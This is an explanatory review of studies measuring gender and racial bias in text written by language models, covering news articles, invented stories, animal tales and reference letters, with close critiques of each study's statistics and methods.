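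The study also describes a fairer comparison, which neither team could afford to run. Human writers would get only the headline, as the models do, and would have to invent the rest or repeat the headline.

### Tone

Every model except GPT-2 was more negative than the journalists in fewer than half of the articles compared. These results don't support the idea that the later models generally wrote more harshly about either group.

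Nor do they show that the models favoured women. Models may write more cheerfully about everyone. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on their articles and found fear in 10.8% of the human texts but only 8.3% to 9.3% of the models' texts, depending on the model. Joy was more common in all six models. To separate kindness to women from general cheerfulness, an auditor needs the change for men as well:

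relative change = (women in model − women in original) − (men in model − men in original)

If the average rating of sentences about women rises from 0.10 to 0.13 while that of sentences about men rises from 0.10 to 0.18, the relative change is −0.05. The tone of sentences about women has improved, but by less than that of sentences about men. Fang and colleagues publish the direction of change only for women and Black people, so readers cannot calculate the relative change from the paper.

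When texts about different groups are compared directly, newer models mostly favour women and Black people. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini's texts about women had a median sentiment of 0.13, against 0.09 for men, and Cohere's Command R+ also wrote more positively about women. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B showed no significant gap between the sexes. Texts about Black people had the highest median of any ethnic group in three of the four models and the second highest in Command R+. The prompts stated the person's identity, so these results may not hold when a name is the only clue.

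Fang and colleagues accept that one sentiment program is not enough and suggest combining several. This would reduce errors, but the programs would still measure how pleasant a sentence is rather than how it treats the person in it. A respectful report of a woman's murder will probably get a low rating, and a patronising profile of a "lovely" female physicist may get a high one. Sheng and colleagues devised their measure of regard because of this difference.

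### Newspapers as the standard

News can be biased in which stories it covers and in how it presents them. Fang and colleagues measured only presentation bias, because journalists had chosen every headline. If a newsroom let a model choose the stories, the imbalance might be different, and their results can't be used to predict it.

Human reporters also differ in how often they use women as sources. Worldwide monitoring in 2025 found that women averaged 29% of the sources in stories produced by women and 24% in stories produced by men, according to The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men*. That 5-point difference is larger than the net change in female words for any of the seven models except Grover, though counting sources is not the same as counting pronouns.

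The choice of human text can change whether a model looks more biased than people. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) examined masculine generics, masculine forms that stand for people of any sex. The models it tested had a higher rate of this bias than one collection of human-written answers and about the same rate as another. Popular media can also be more skewed than the public's views. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) asked 695 people in several countries which sex they associated with 22 roles, and compared their answers with studies of films and television. Women played 15.7% of the doctors and 5.9% of the professors in a cross-country sample of films, well below what the survey answers would suggest. A model that copied those films would match its human baseline but include fewer women in these roles than most people would expect.

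### A small base model against a finished product

LLaMA-7B and ChatGPT differ in size and training, and the prompt also suited ChatGPT better. A base model like LLaMA-7B treats an instruction to write an article as text to continue, and may not produce a news article at all. In trial runs, Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found that some outputs were incoherent when the prompt contained too few words from the article, so they supplied the first three. A rambling continuation will usually have a different share of female words from the original article, so poor writing may account for some of LLaMA-7B's distance from it.

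GPT-3-davinci helps to separate the explanations, because it matched ChatGPT's listed size but had no human-feedback training. On gender words, ChatGPT scored 0.0768 better than LLaMA-7B, and GPT-3-davinci scored 0.0618 better. On race, the leads were 0.0582 and 0.0474. So the older model had about four-fifths of ChatGPT's lead over LLaMA-7B on both word scores, without the training that Fang and colleagues credit. The remaining fifth is small, and on race it could be chance.

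A fair comparison between the companies would have matched davinci with LLaMA-65B, or ChatGPT with a version of LLaMA that Meta had trained to hold conversations. The published result supports only the narrower claim that an early version of ChatGPT wrote articles more like those of the *Times* and Reuters than the smallest LLaMA did.

### GPT-2 against CNN and Fox News

A study of television news had a different result, mainly because it used people to judge bias. In *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts for each combination of network (CNN or Fox News) and topic (abortion or immigration). They trained GPT-2 further on these transcripts and prompted it with the word "abortion" or "immigration" to generate an equal number of articles. Three graduate students then judged whether articles were biased against particular groups.

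| Judgement | Human | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, abortion: biased against women | 17% | 19% |
| Fox News, abortion: biased against women | 14% | 13% |
| CNN, immigration: biased against immigrants | 24% | 17% |
| Fox News, immigration: biased against immigrants | 33% | 23% |

None of these four differences is statistically significant. At CNN, about two human articles and no machine ones were biased against Black people, and at Fox News the reverse was true. The only comparison for a particular ethnic group that was significant at the 5% level was at Fox News, whose transcripts were more often biased against Hispanic people than GPT-2's versions. Nah and colleagues conclude that machine news is "not necessarily more biased", which fits these results. *Beyond the Byline*, a summary from the lead researcher's own college, the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications,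 goes further and reports less biased machine content on gender as well as race, but the figures for women do not support the claim about gender.

The sample was too small to reliably detect moderate differences. The published test statistics are consistent with about 70 human and 70 machine articles for each network and topic. With samples of that size, a test would detect a real difference between rates of 15% and 25% less than a third of the time.

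Length affects this comparison too, but in the other direction. After cleaning, the human transcripts averaged between 2,561 and 4,665 words, while GPT-2's articles averaged a little over 500. A transcript five to nine times as long has many more chances to include a biased remark, so the comparison makes the humans look worse, even though GPT-2 may have been more biased per page.

The word counts show a clearer change. White people's share of ethnic words in the immigration coverage rose from 38.5% to 74.6% in the text based on CNN and from 36.6% to 68.9% in the text based on Fox News. Asian people's share fell to just over 1%. The word lists included nationalities, such as "Russian" and "Mexican", so they only loosely measure race. Compared with the human transcripts, the share of female words was higher in the text based on CNN and lower in the text based on Fox News. A model can evidently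 focus on White people without writing anything that readers judge to be biased against other groups.

### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding of the seven-model news study is that White people had a larger share of the coverage, and Black people a smaller share, in every model's articles than in the two newspapers'. The study can't show how much of this difference comes from what the models learned about race and how much comes from information they lacked about the story.

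Only Grover still shows a clear loss for women. The net changes in the other six models are close to zero, though the pronoun counts suggest a small loss in the first LLaMA models that other base models of the same period did not share. There is no good evidence that the later models in the study wrote about women or Black people more harshly than journalists did. GPT-2 probably did write more rudely about both groups, though it may have been just as rude about everyone else. Its toxicity ratings rose in most articles, and they had little room to fall because the originals had almost no toxicity.

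## Who appears in the stories that models invent, and in what roles?

A request for a story lets the model choose the characters, whereas a news headline largely determines who will be in the article. In stories from five leading models of 2023, White characters were over-represented, and characters with distinctively Black names mostly appeared as the person who needs help. Women did appear in those stories, and in somewhat later models they were a large majority of the main characters in stories about jobs. But when researchers asked six models in late 2025 for stories about talking animals, only about one animal in fifty was female.

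### Half a million stories about Americans

Shieh and colleagues collected 100,000 stories from each of five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, the smallest Llama 2 chat model, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, with 15 set in school, 15 at work and 20 among partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario had a neutral version and an unequal one, and each model wrote 1,000 stories for every version. The prompts asked for at most 100 words and did not specify the characters' race or sex.

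The neutral school prompts describe a student who excels in a subject such as maths, while the unequal ones describe a star student who mentors a struggling student. The neutral work prompts include a doctor on an overtime shift and a cashier who enjoys meeting customers. In the unequal versions, the doctor treats a patient in need and the cashier catches a customer stealing. "Neutral" is slightly misleading, because the people in the neutral school and work prompts are all doing well. Those prompts test which groups appear as successful people, a narrower question than which groups appear at all.

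To measure omission, the researchers used the neutral stories and calculated a representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

A ratio of 1 means a group's share of the characters matches its share of the population. The lowest White share for any model and setting was 71.0%, in ChatGPT 3.5's school stories. White people made up 58.9% of the US population in 2022, so the ratio is 71.0 / 58.9, or 1.21. The highest share was 84.1%, in PaLM 2's stories about relationships, for a ratio of 1.43. For minority racial groups, the median ratio across the five models was between 0.22 and 0.66, depending on the group and the setting. Black people were 13.6% of the population, so a ratio in that range would make them between 3% and 9% of the characters.

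Comparing the school stories with the census understates how much they over-represent White characters, because only 45.3% of pupils in American public schools were White in autumn 2021. Using that figure instead raises ChatGPT 3.5's ratio from 1.21 to 1.57.

Women were slightly over-represented, with a median ratio of 1.07, but ChatGPT 4 wrote more about boys in the school stories.

### Who helps and who needs help

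Minority characters became much more common when the prompt added a second, weaker role. Shieh and colleagues measured this with a subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = group's share of the weaker roles / group's share of the stronger roles

The five models wrote 75,000 school stories that each had one star student and one struggling student. A character called Jamal, a name whose bearers are 73.4% Black, was the struggling student in 211 stories (0.28%) and the star in 40 (0.05%), a ratio of 211 / 40 = 5.28. A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often in the weaker role. For John, a name whose bearers are 88.0% White, the counts are 3,005 and 5,239, and the ratio is 0.57.

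In the work stories, Jamal had the weaker role 154 times and the stronger role once, a ratio of 154. One more story with Jamal as the doctor or the lawyer would have cut the ratio to 77. The study's most dramatic claim, that some groups are over a thousand times more likely to be subordinate than dominant, depends on similarly small counts of dominant roles. These ratios reliably show which role was more common, but they are too sensitive to one or two stories to measure how much more common it was.

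To avoid relying on any one name, the researchers recalculated the ratio for names with at least a 1% likelihood of belonging to a group, then 2%, and so on up to 100%, and took the median. They did this separately for each race, sex, model and setting. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were subordinate in 104 of the 120 combinations, and White characters in 1 of 30.

The models differed greatly. For each model, the table adds up the published counts in all three settings for the most common names, up to nine, whose bearers are more than 60% Black.

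| Model | Neutral stories | Stronger role | Weaker role | Subordination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 5 | 9 | 40 | 4.4 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 34 | 24 | 166 | 6.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 19 | 199 | 385 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 1.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 176 | 1,258 | 100 | 0.08 |

PaLM 2 appears to favour Black characters only because of one name, Amari. It made Amari the star student in 1,251 school stories and the struggling student in only 2. Without Amari, its counts are 7 and 97, and the ratio of weaker to stronger roles rises to 13.9. Claude 2.0's figure also depends on one name, "Jones", which had the stronger role 135 times. Jones is usually a surname, so many of these characters were probably a "Dr Jones" of no particular race. Without them, Claude's ratio is 6.0. Claude also wrote 338 of the 401 stories in which Jamal had the weaker role, so the often-quoted Jamal figures mainly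 describe Claude.

Llama 2 has a nearly even ratio of 1.1, but its 100,000 stories contain only 27 characters with distinctively Black names. Because it wrote about so few Black characters, by this count it subordinated them less than either ChatGPT model did.

In stories set at school, female characters were more often the star student than the struggling one, but in stories set at work they were more often the patient, client or new employee. The advantage at school went mainly to White girls, whose median subordination ratio was 0.25, while White men had the advantage at work, with a median of 0.69. The man had the stronger position in 66.4% of the 14,282 stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances.

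Shieh and colleagues also read stories closely to look for stereotypes. In one story by Claude, Jamal is a father of three who has lost his job, and a social worker called Sara arranges food deliveries, summer meals and a payment plan for him. He does nothing for himself and thanks her at the end. The researchers call this the "white savior" pattern. They formally coded only 24 stories for such patterns, too few to show how common the stereotype is.

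### What a first name reveals about race

The figures for White, Black, Latino and Asian characters are based on Florida's voter records, while those for Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander characters are based on Wikipedia data on people's countries of origin. Some names are associated with different races in Florida than elsewhere. Pierre counts as 67.9% Black and Rohan as 60.5%, probably because of Florida's large Haitian and Jamaican communities. In a story set in an American classroom, Pierre may well be French and Rohan Indian. The two names account for 69 of the 166 weaker roles in ChatGPT 4's row of the table. Without them, the model's ratio falls from 6.9 to 4.0, still far above 1.

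The method can also mistake Black characters for White ones. About 83% of Florida's Sarahs are White, so a character called Sarah counts as mostly White even if the story describes her as Black. Many Black Americans have names that are also common among White Americans, and the method can't identify Black characters with such names.

Some of the omission may come from the models' repetitive choice of names rather than from a link between race and success. The stories contain 612,181 named characters but only 2,928 different first names, and Sarah and John alone account for about 26% of the characters. A model that keeps reusing the most popular names will over-represent the majority group, because the most popular names in a mostly White country are mostly White ones. Repetition can't explain the subordination, though, because if the models were only choosing popular names, Jamal would be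 equally rare in dominant and subordinate roles.

### Women as main characters in stories about jobs

Women were a slight majority in the 2023 stories and a much larger one in a later experiment. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in a given job and include the character's full name. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations, or 79,500 in all. A program inferred the main character's sex from the name, and it was right for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked by hand.

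Women made up between 65% and over 80% of the main characters in most models. They held at least 80% of the roles in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. People see some of the jobs that went mostly to women, such as lawyer, as gender-neutral or slightly male. By contrast, GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019, made 82.0% of its main characters men.

Chen and colleagues used two baselines. One was US labour statistics. The other was a 2003 survey in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed to them. For each baseline, they asked whether the models put the occupations in the same order, from the most female to the most male. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of occupations:

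tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The order can stay the same even when the overall share of women is far too high. Suppose women are 5% of mechanics, 40% of lawyers and 87% of nurses, and a model makes them 40%, 80% and 99%. Tau is 1 because the order of the three jobs is the same, even though women are over-represented in all of them.

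| Model | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with people's stereotypes | Men's share compared with labour statistics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.70 | −20.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | −14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.61 | 0.69 | −28.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.62 | 0.72 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.67 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.64 | −22.5 |
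| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | −29.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | −19.5 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 favoured women by almost the same amount, but Llama followed the stereotypical order of jobs more closely. If ties are ignored, GPT-4o ordered about 78% of the pairs of jobs the same way as the survey (tau = 0.57), and Llama about 85% (tau = 0.70).

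All ten models matched the stereotypes more closely than they matched the workforce, which is Chen and colleagues' main conclusion. But the differences are small, from 0.03 for GPT-4o to 0.12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers don't test them for statistical significance. The stereotypes also overlap with the workforce data, since people know that most nurses are women. It is safer to conclude that the models added women to nearly every occupation without changing which occupations have the highest share of women.

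Counting main characters also leaves out the other people in the story. If a model makes both a lawyer and her anxious client women, this study counts only the lawyer, as a woman in a leading role. The subordination ratio would count both women, the lawyer in a dominant role and the client in a subordinate one.

### More women, described differently

Even when the main character is a woman, a model may describe her differently from a man in the same job. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More of the Same* with character sketches and short biographies, which are similar to stories. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B to describe people in 63 occupations without specifying their sex, then sorted the answers by the pronouns and titles used. Women again outnumbered men on average.

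For each model and job, Mickel and colleagues then found the words that distinguished the texts about women from those about men. They compared these words with the ones the same model used when the prompt did ask for a woman or a man. The comparison relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together:

bias score = average distance to the words for requested women − average distance to the words for requested men

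Each distance is measured from a word to its nearest match in the other set. If the distinctive words in texts about women are 0.20 from the words the model uses when asked to describe a woman and 0.35 from those it uses when asked to describe a man, the score is 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15. A negative score means that the text is closer to the model's descriptions of women, and a score of 0 means that it is equally close to both.

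The scores for women and men differed significantly, and the average gap was wider in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5. Occupation can't explain the differences, because women were always compared with men in the same job. Mickel and colleagues linked words such as "compassionate", "empathetic" and "inspiration" to stereotypes of women. None of these words is an insult, and readers may disagree about how much harm they do. But if a model invents more female characters and keeps describing them this way, the stereotype appears in more texts.

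### Animals without a sex

In stories about animals, female characters are no longer the majority. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the line "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'" and asked them to continue it in up to three sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the models' temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose words. Each model wrote 50 stories for every combination, for a total of 23,800. A program then found the pronouns that referred to the animal.

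The human baseline came from an earlier survey by *The Pudding*, an online magazine, in which 1,327 people continued the same line. The magazine told them the survey was about "predictive tendencies" to keep them from guessing that it was about gender. In the table, the neutral column includes animals called "it" and animals with no pronoun. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the female share of the animals that were given a sex.

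| Writer | Neutral | Male | Female | Female share where sex is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
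| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 animals were female, and more than half of those were cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories. The true total may be lower, since a hand check found that about a fifth of the animals the program had labelled female were not. Claude was the only model that produced at least one female character for each of the seven kinds of animal, while Mistral's nine female characters were all cats.

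OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.1, did worse than the older GPT-4o. It gave animals a sex much more often, and the share of animals that were male was 25 percentage points higher, while the female share was one point lower. OLMo 3, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rarely gave an animal a sex, but when it did, its split between males and females was close to the human one.

The overall figures for people and models are not fully comparable, because every animal in the survey went to the river, while the models' stories also include the farm, the kitchen and the store. In the river stories alone, 31.6% of the models' animals were male and 2.8% were female. On the same task, then, the models made animals male less often than people did, and female far less often. People made an animal female almost five times as often as the models did, compared with six times in the overall figures.

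### How much of the gap is neutrality?

Finkley and colleagues argue that the models' preference for neutral language is what erases female characters. Their own figures suggest that the preference for males matters more. The share of female characters is the product of two things:

female share of all animals = share given a sex × female share of those

In the river stories, the models gave 34.4% of animals a sex and made 8.1% of those female, so 2.8% of all their animals were female. People gave 53.2% of animals a sex and made 25.2% of those female, or 13.4% of all their animals. If the models had still given a sex to 34.4% of animals but made the same share of those female as people did, 8.7% of all their animals would have been female. If they had instead given animals a sex as often as people did but still made 8.1% of those female, only 4.3% would have been.

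This calculation treats neutrality and the choice of sex as separate, but they may not be. People made cats female more often than any other animal. In the river stories, models left 88.6% of cats neutral, while people left 52.7%. Models left a smaller share of dogs neutral than people did, 35.9% against 43.3%. If models mostly use "it" for characters they would otherwise have called "she", neutrality also contributes to the lopsided split between the sexes. The study can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows what a model would have written instead of "it".

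### Why women dominate one kind of story and vanish from another

The choice of models does not explain the difference between the two experiments, because GPT-4o was tested in both. Most of the human workers in its stories were women, but only 7% of the animals given a sex were female.

The prompts explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, and most names indicate a sex, so the models could rarely leave it unspecified. A three-sentence story about "the bear" needs neither a name nor a pronoun. Such omissions would reduce the numbers of male and female animals, but they would turn a female majority into a male one only if the models left out "she" in particular.

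The models' training data probably matters too. Walsh and *The Pudding* examined 300 popular children's books and found that most of the common animals were usually male. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, and only cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female. Finkley and colleagues also cite research that found that the share of human characters who were female rose steadily in children's books during the twentieth century, while the share of female animals did not. A model trained on such books could learn to assign gender differently to people and animals.

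Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers have also corrected their models for stories about human occupations, which researchers and journalists often test, but not for stories about animals. This hypothesis would fit both results, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not ask the same models for comparable stories about people. Researchers could test it directly by replacing "the bear" with "the lawyer" in the same sentence, and by asking for the full name of a bear who practises law. If the bear lawyer were usually female, the wording of the prompt would explain most of the contrast, whereas a bear lawyer who was still usually male would suggest that the cause was the choice of an animal as the character.

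### Black characters in newer models

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Finkley and colleagues measured race, and no study from 2026 appears to have repeated the half-million-story count with current models. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a November study of older characters in generated stories, cites earlier work for the claim that such stories often omit minority groups or give them subordinate roles. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) covers race in over 1.5 million profiles from four models, including Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek V3, but each profile describes only one person, so it can't show who helps whom.

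In a small South African study, *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, each with twelve different names, and collected 96 stories between September 2025 and February 2026. The character gets out of bed in one opening and collects a school-leaving certificate in the other. Like any swap test, the study can't measure whom the models leave out, but it can compare the lives they gave the characters.

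Characters with Black African names usually lived in or near townships, had little money and hoped to improve their circumstances. In the stories about Black young men, the father was often dead or missing. Characters with Afrikaner names had plans and prospects. Grok gave one, called Schalk, a full bursary to study mechanical engineering at Stellenbosch. The women had rich feelings and close families, while the men had projects to work on. One woman, whose name, Nompilo Tshuma, Grok took from the prompt, spent her story thinking about a text message from a former lover.

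The pattern resembles the 2023 results, but this evidence is much weaker. McKenna and Tshuma had only one story for each combination of name, opening and model, and they interpreted the stories themselves without publishing counts. They describe their findings as suggestive. Some of their most striking contrasts also appear to mix the two openings. For example, Nompilo's story opens with getting out of bed and Schalk's with receiving exam results, which would lead almost any writer to mention university and plans for the coming year. A fair comparison would use the same opening for both names and repeat the test hundreds of times.

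## How do models describe women and Black people in letters, biographies and character sketches?

When a prompt gave a person's sex and race, models from 2023 and 2024 wrote more about leadership and achievement for men and White people, and more about helping for women and Black people. In a reference letter, the difference between men and women was about one sentence in twenty. Few of the words were unkind, so a check for negative language would miss most of the pattern. When two models summarised care records, one played down women's illnesses and the other treated men and women alike.

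### The first audits of reference letters

A model can't leave out a person named in the prompt, so audits of letters look only at how it describes that person. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) began the audits of reference letters with *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They first gave ChatGPT only a name, sex, age and occupation, and collected 120 letters. Kelly and Joseph were both 22-year-old students at the same university, but ChatGPT called Kelly a "well-liked member" of the community and Joseph a "natural leader".

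The researchers counted words from nine lists and calculated an odds ratio for each:

odds ratio = odds of a listed word in men's letters / odds of a listed word in women's letters

A ratio above 1 means the words are more common in men's letters. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, which present a person as taking charge and getting things done, and 1.07 for leadership words. It was 0.91 for communal words, which present a person as caring for others and working well with them, and 0.84 for words about personal life. Professional words were equally common in men's and women's letters. The differences are modest and the sample was small, and the researchers treated the test as preliminary.

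The main experiment gave the models much more information. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each with the same career, and asked for a letter based on each version. This swap test produced 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, an early model built on LLaMA. For one biography, ChatGPT described the man as "a true original, unafraid to speak his mind" (agentic) and wrote that the woman "is able to collaborate well with others" (communal).

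A classifier then labelled every sentence. Men's letters had a larger share of agentic sentences in both models, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Men's letters were also more formal and more positive, but the evidence for each of these differences was weak in one of the two models. When Wan and a colleague later tested the classifier on new sentences, it was right only 66% of the time. Random mistakes would make a difference between the sexes look smaller, but a classifier that reacted to the word "she" could create a difference that wasn't there.

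Wan and colleagues also claim that the models amplified the bias in details they made up, but their figures don't support this. They tested whether the invented sentences were more agentic than the whole letter for men, and less agentic for women. The invented sentences were less agentic for women, but the test for men gave a p-value of 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. The invented sentences were therefore less agentic for both sexes. Formality and positivity also changed in the same direction for men and women.

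*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same pattern with many more names. Assistants typed prompts into ChatGPT-3.5 and collected 1,400 letters, most for 100 common male and 100 common female names. The letters supported applications for a research position, an early career award or a "kind colleague" award, and each prompt had a short and a long version.

Letters about women contained more social words, such as "family" and "friend", than letters about men on five of the six prompts. On four, they had more communal words or more of the words that guides for referees advise against, such as "hardworking". They had fewer agentic words on the short versions of the two award prompts but more on the long versions, and there was no difference on either research prompt.

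Even the choice of names could reverse the result. Across the 200 names, the short early-career prompt produced fewer agentic words for women than for men. But when the same prompt was used to generate 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James, Mary got more. The finding that women get more communal language is more dependable than the finding that they get less agentic language, and comparing one Kelly with one Joseph is weak evidence for either.

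### Agency by sex and race

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, studied race as well as gender and built a better classifier. They had GPT-3.5 write an agentic and a communal version of sentences from Wikipedia biographies. Two native English speakers labelled the results, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. They used most of the remaining 3,724 sentences to train BERT, a small language model that is good at classifying text. BERT labelled 91.7% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46.7% for a method that counts words from agentic and communal lists.

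The classifier has no neutral category, so it has to label a sentence such as "Emily is a 30-year-old chef" as agentic or communal, although it is neither. The classifier is probably less accurate on real letters, which contain many neutral sentences, than on the test set.

Each text gets an agency score:

agency score = percentage of agentic sentences − percentage of communal sentences

In ChatGPT's letters for men, 57.9% of sentences were agentic and 42.1% communal, for a score of 15.8 (the first percentage minus the second). In its letters for women, the shares were 53.3% and 46.7%, for a score of 6.5. The agentic share was just under 5 percentage points higher for men, or about one more sentence in a letter of twenty. The scores differ by twice as much, 9.3 points, because replacing a communal sentence with an agentic one raises one percentage and lowers the other.

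The three models were a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 (called ChatGPT in the study), Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each received 5,400 prompts that gave a person's name, sex and race and asked for a biography, a reference letter or a student's review of a professor. The table shows men's average agency score minus women's.

| Text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
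|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 (human) | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 (human) | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 (model-written) | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Wan and Chang conclude that the models are more biased than human writers. The reviews support this, but in the biographies only Mistral showed a larger difference between men and women than human writers did, and by less than a point. The human biographies also describe real men and women who had different careers, whereas the prompts gave the models the same occupations for both sexes.

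The human figure for reviews is an average of very uneven results. In reviews students posted online, men scored 43.9 points higher than women in accounting, and women scored 20.8 points higher than men in fine arts. Some departments had only about 20 reviews of women. The difference between students and models was much larger than the average difference between men and women. About 78% of the sentences in the students' reviews were agentic, compared with 33% to 44% in the models' reviews. Unless the classifier misread the students' style, the models described all professors in more communal terms than students did.

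Wan and Chang could not find a large public collection of human-written letters, so for comparison they used letters that ChatGPT and Alpaca had written from full biographies in the earlier study. The row for those letters still suggests that the difference between the sexes roughly halves when a model has a real career to describe. With only a name and an occupation, the model has to fill most of the letter with generic praise, where stereotypes can appear more easily.

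Real recommendation letters for men and women differ slightly. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,992 letters for doctors applying to an American anaesthesiology training programme. The researchers masked names and changed every "he" to "she", "father" to "mother" and so on, then trained three models to guess the applicant's sex from the remaining text.

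The best model was right 63% of the time. The researchers describe this as well above chance, though always answering "male" would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the applicants were men. The macro F1 score is a fairer measure because it gives equal weight to performance on men and on women. The best model scored 0.577, compared with roughly 0.5 for random guessing, so some clues to gender remained, but they were weak.

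Some of the gendered wording in the letters Alexander and colleagues studied also appears in letters written by ChatGPT. "Respectful" and "humble" were associated with men in these letters and were among the adjectives most typical of men in Wan and colleagues' ChatGPT letters, while "emotional" was associated with women in both. A few shared words are weak evidence, but we would expect them if ChatGPT had learned from letters like these. Alexander and colleagues had no data on who got a place, so they could not test whether the wording affected anyone's career.

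### Black women and White men

The next table gives the agency scores by race and sex. A negative score means that most sentences were communal.

| Model and text | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biographies | −12.3 | −20.5 | −25.5 | −28.9 |
| ChatGPT, reviews | −28.0 | −33.5 | −36.1 | −38.5 |
| ChatGPT, letters | 19.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| Mistral, biographies | 21.4 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
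| Mistral, reviews | −4.3 | −11.3 | −16.1 | −24.1 |
| Mistral, letters | 9.1 | −2.9 | −0.8 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 14.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3, reviews | −11.4 | −18.1 | −29.0 | −40.1 |
| Llama 3, letters | 25.8 | 16.6 | 13.0 | 5.5 |

In all nine rows, men score higher than women of the same race, and White people score higher than Black people of the same sex, so Black women always have the lowest score of the four groups. The figures for reviews are the least certain because they come from only 75 prompts for each combination of race and sex.

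The paper's title fits the results less well when Hispanic and Asian people are included. Hispanic women had the lowest score in four of the nine rows, and Asian men scored higher than White men in four rows. ChatGPT's and Llama 3's letters were the only rows where White men scored highest and Black women scored lowest.

In Wan and Chang's study, Black women had the disadvantages of both race and sex, but there is little sign of an extra disadvantage from the combination. An extra disadvantage should make the difference between men and women larger among Black people than among White people, but it was smaller in six of the nine rows. Wan and Chang report that bias is especially severe where race and sex combine, but they measure bias by the variance of scores across groups. The variance across eight combinations of race and sex reflects differences of both kinds, so it will usually be higher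 than the variance across races or sexes alone.

By that measure, Llama 3 was the most biased of the three models overall, largely because of its professor reviews. The paper's text also lists biographies among Llama 3's worst tasks, but in the published scores it had the lowest bias of the three on biographies. Wan and Chang found no public collection of human texts that recorded race, so it is unknown whether the models treat Black people worse than human writers do.

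### Telling the model to be fair

Wan and Chang then repeated the experiment, ending each prompt with an instruction to show no gender or racial bias in language agency. Averaged over the three kinds of text, their bias score barely changed for ChatGPT (34.4 to 35.5), rose for Mistral (45.8 to 57.1) and fell for Llama 3 (56.8 to 34.0). They conclude that such instructions fail to solve the problem and often make it worse.

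The detailed results are more encouraging for women and Black people. The table shows the differences in agency score between groups, before and after the instruction. A negative number means women or Black people had the higher score.

| Model and text | Men minus women | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biographies | 8.5 → 7.3 | 10.8 → 5.4 |
| ChatGPT, reviews | 6.6 → −5.1 | 6.5 → −7.3 |
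| ChatGPT, letters | 9.3 → 2.3 | 5.9 → −0.3 |
| Mistral, biographies | 10.9 → 6.0 | 7.6 → −0.8 |
| Mistral, reviews | 8.1 → 15.3 | 12.3 → −1.9 |
| Mistral, letters | 10.8 → 11.7 | 6.2 → 11.7 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 8.5 → 8.2 | 8.8 → 7.8 |
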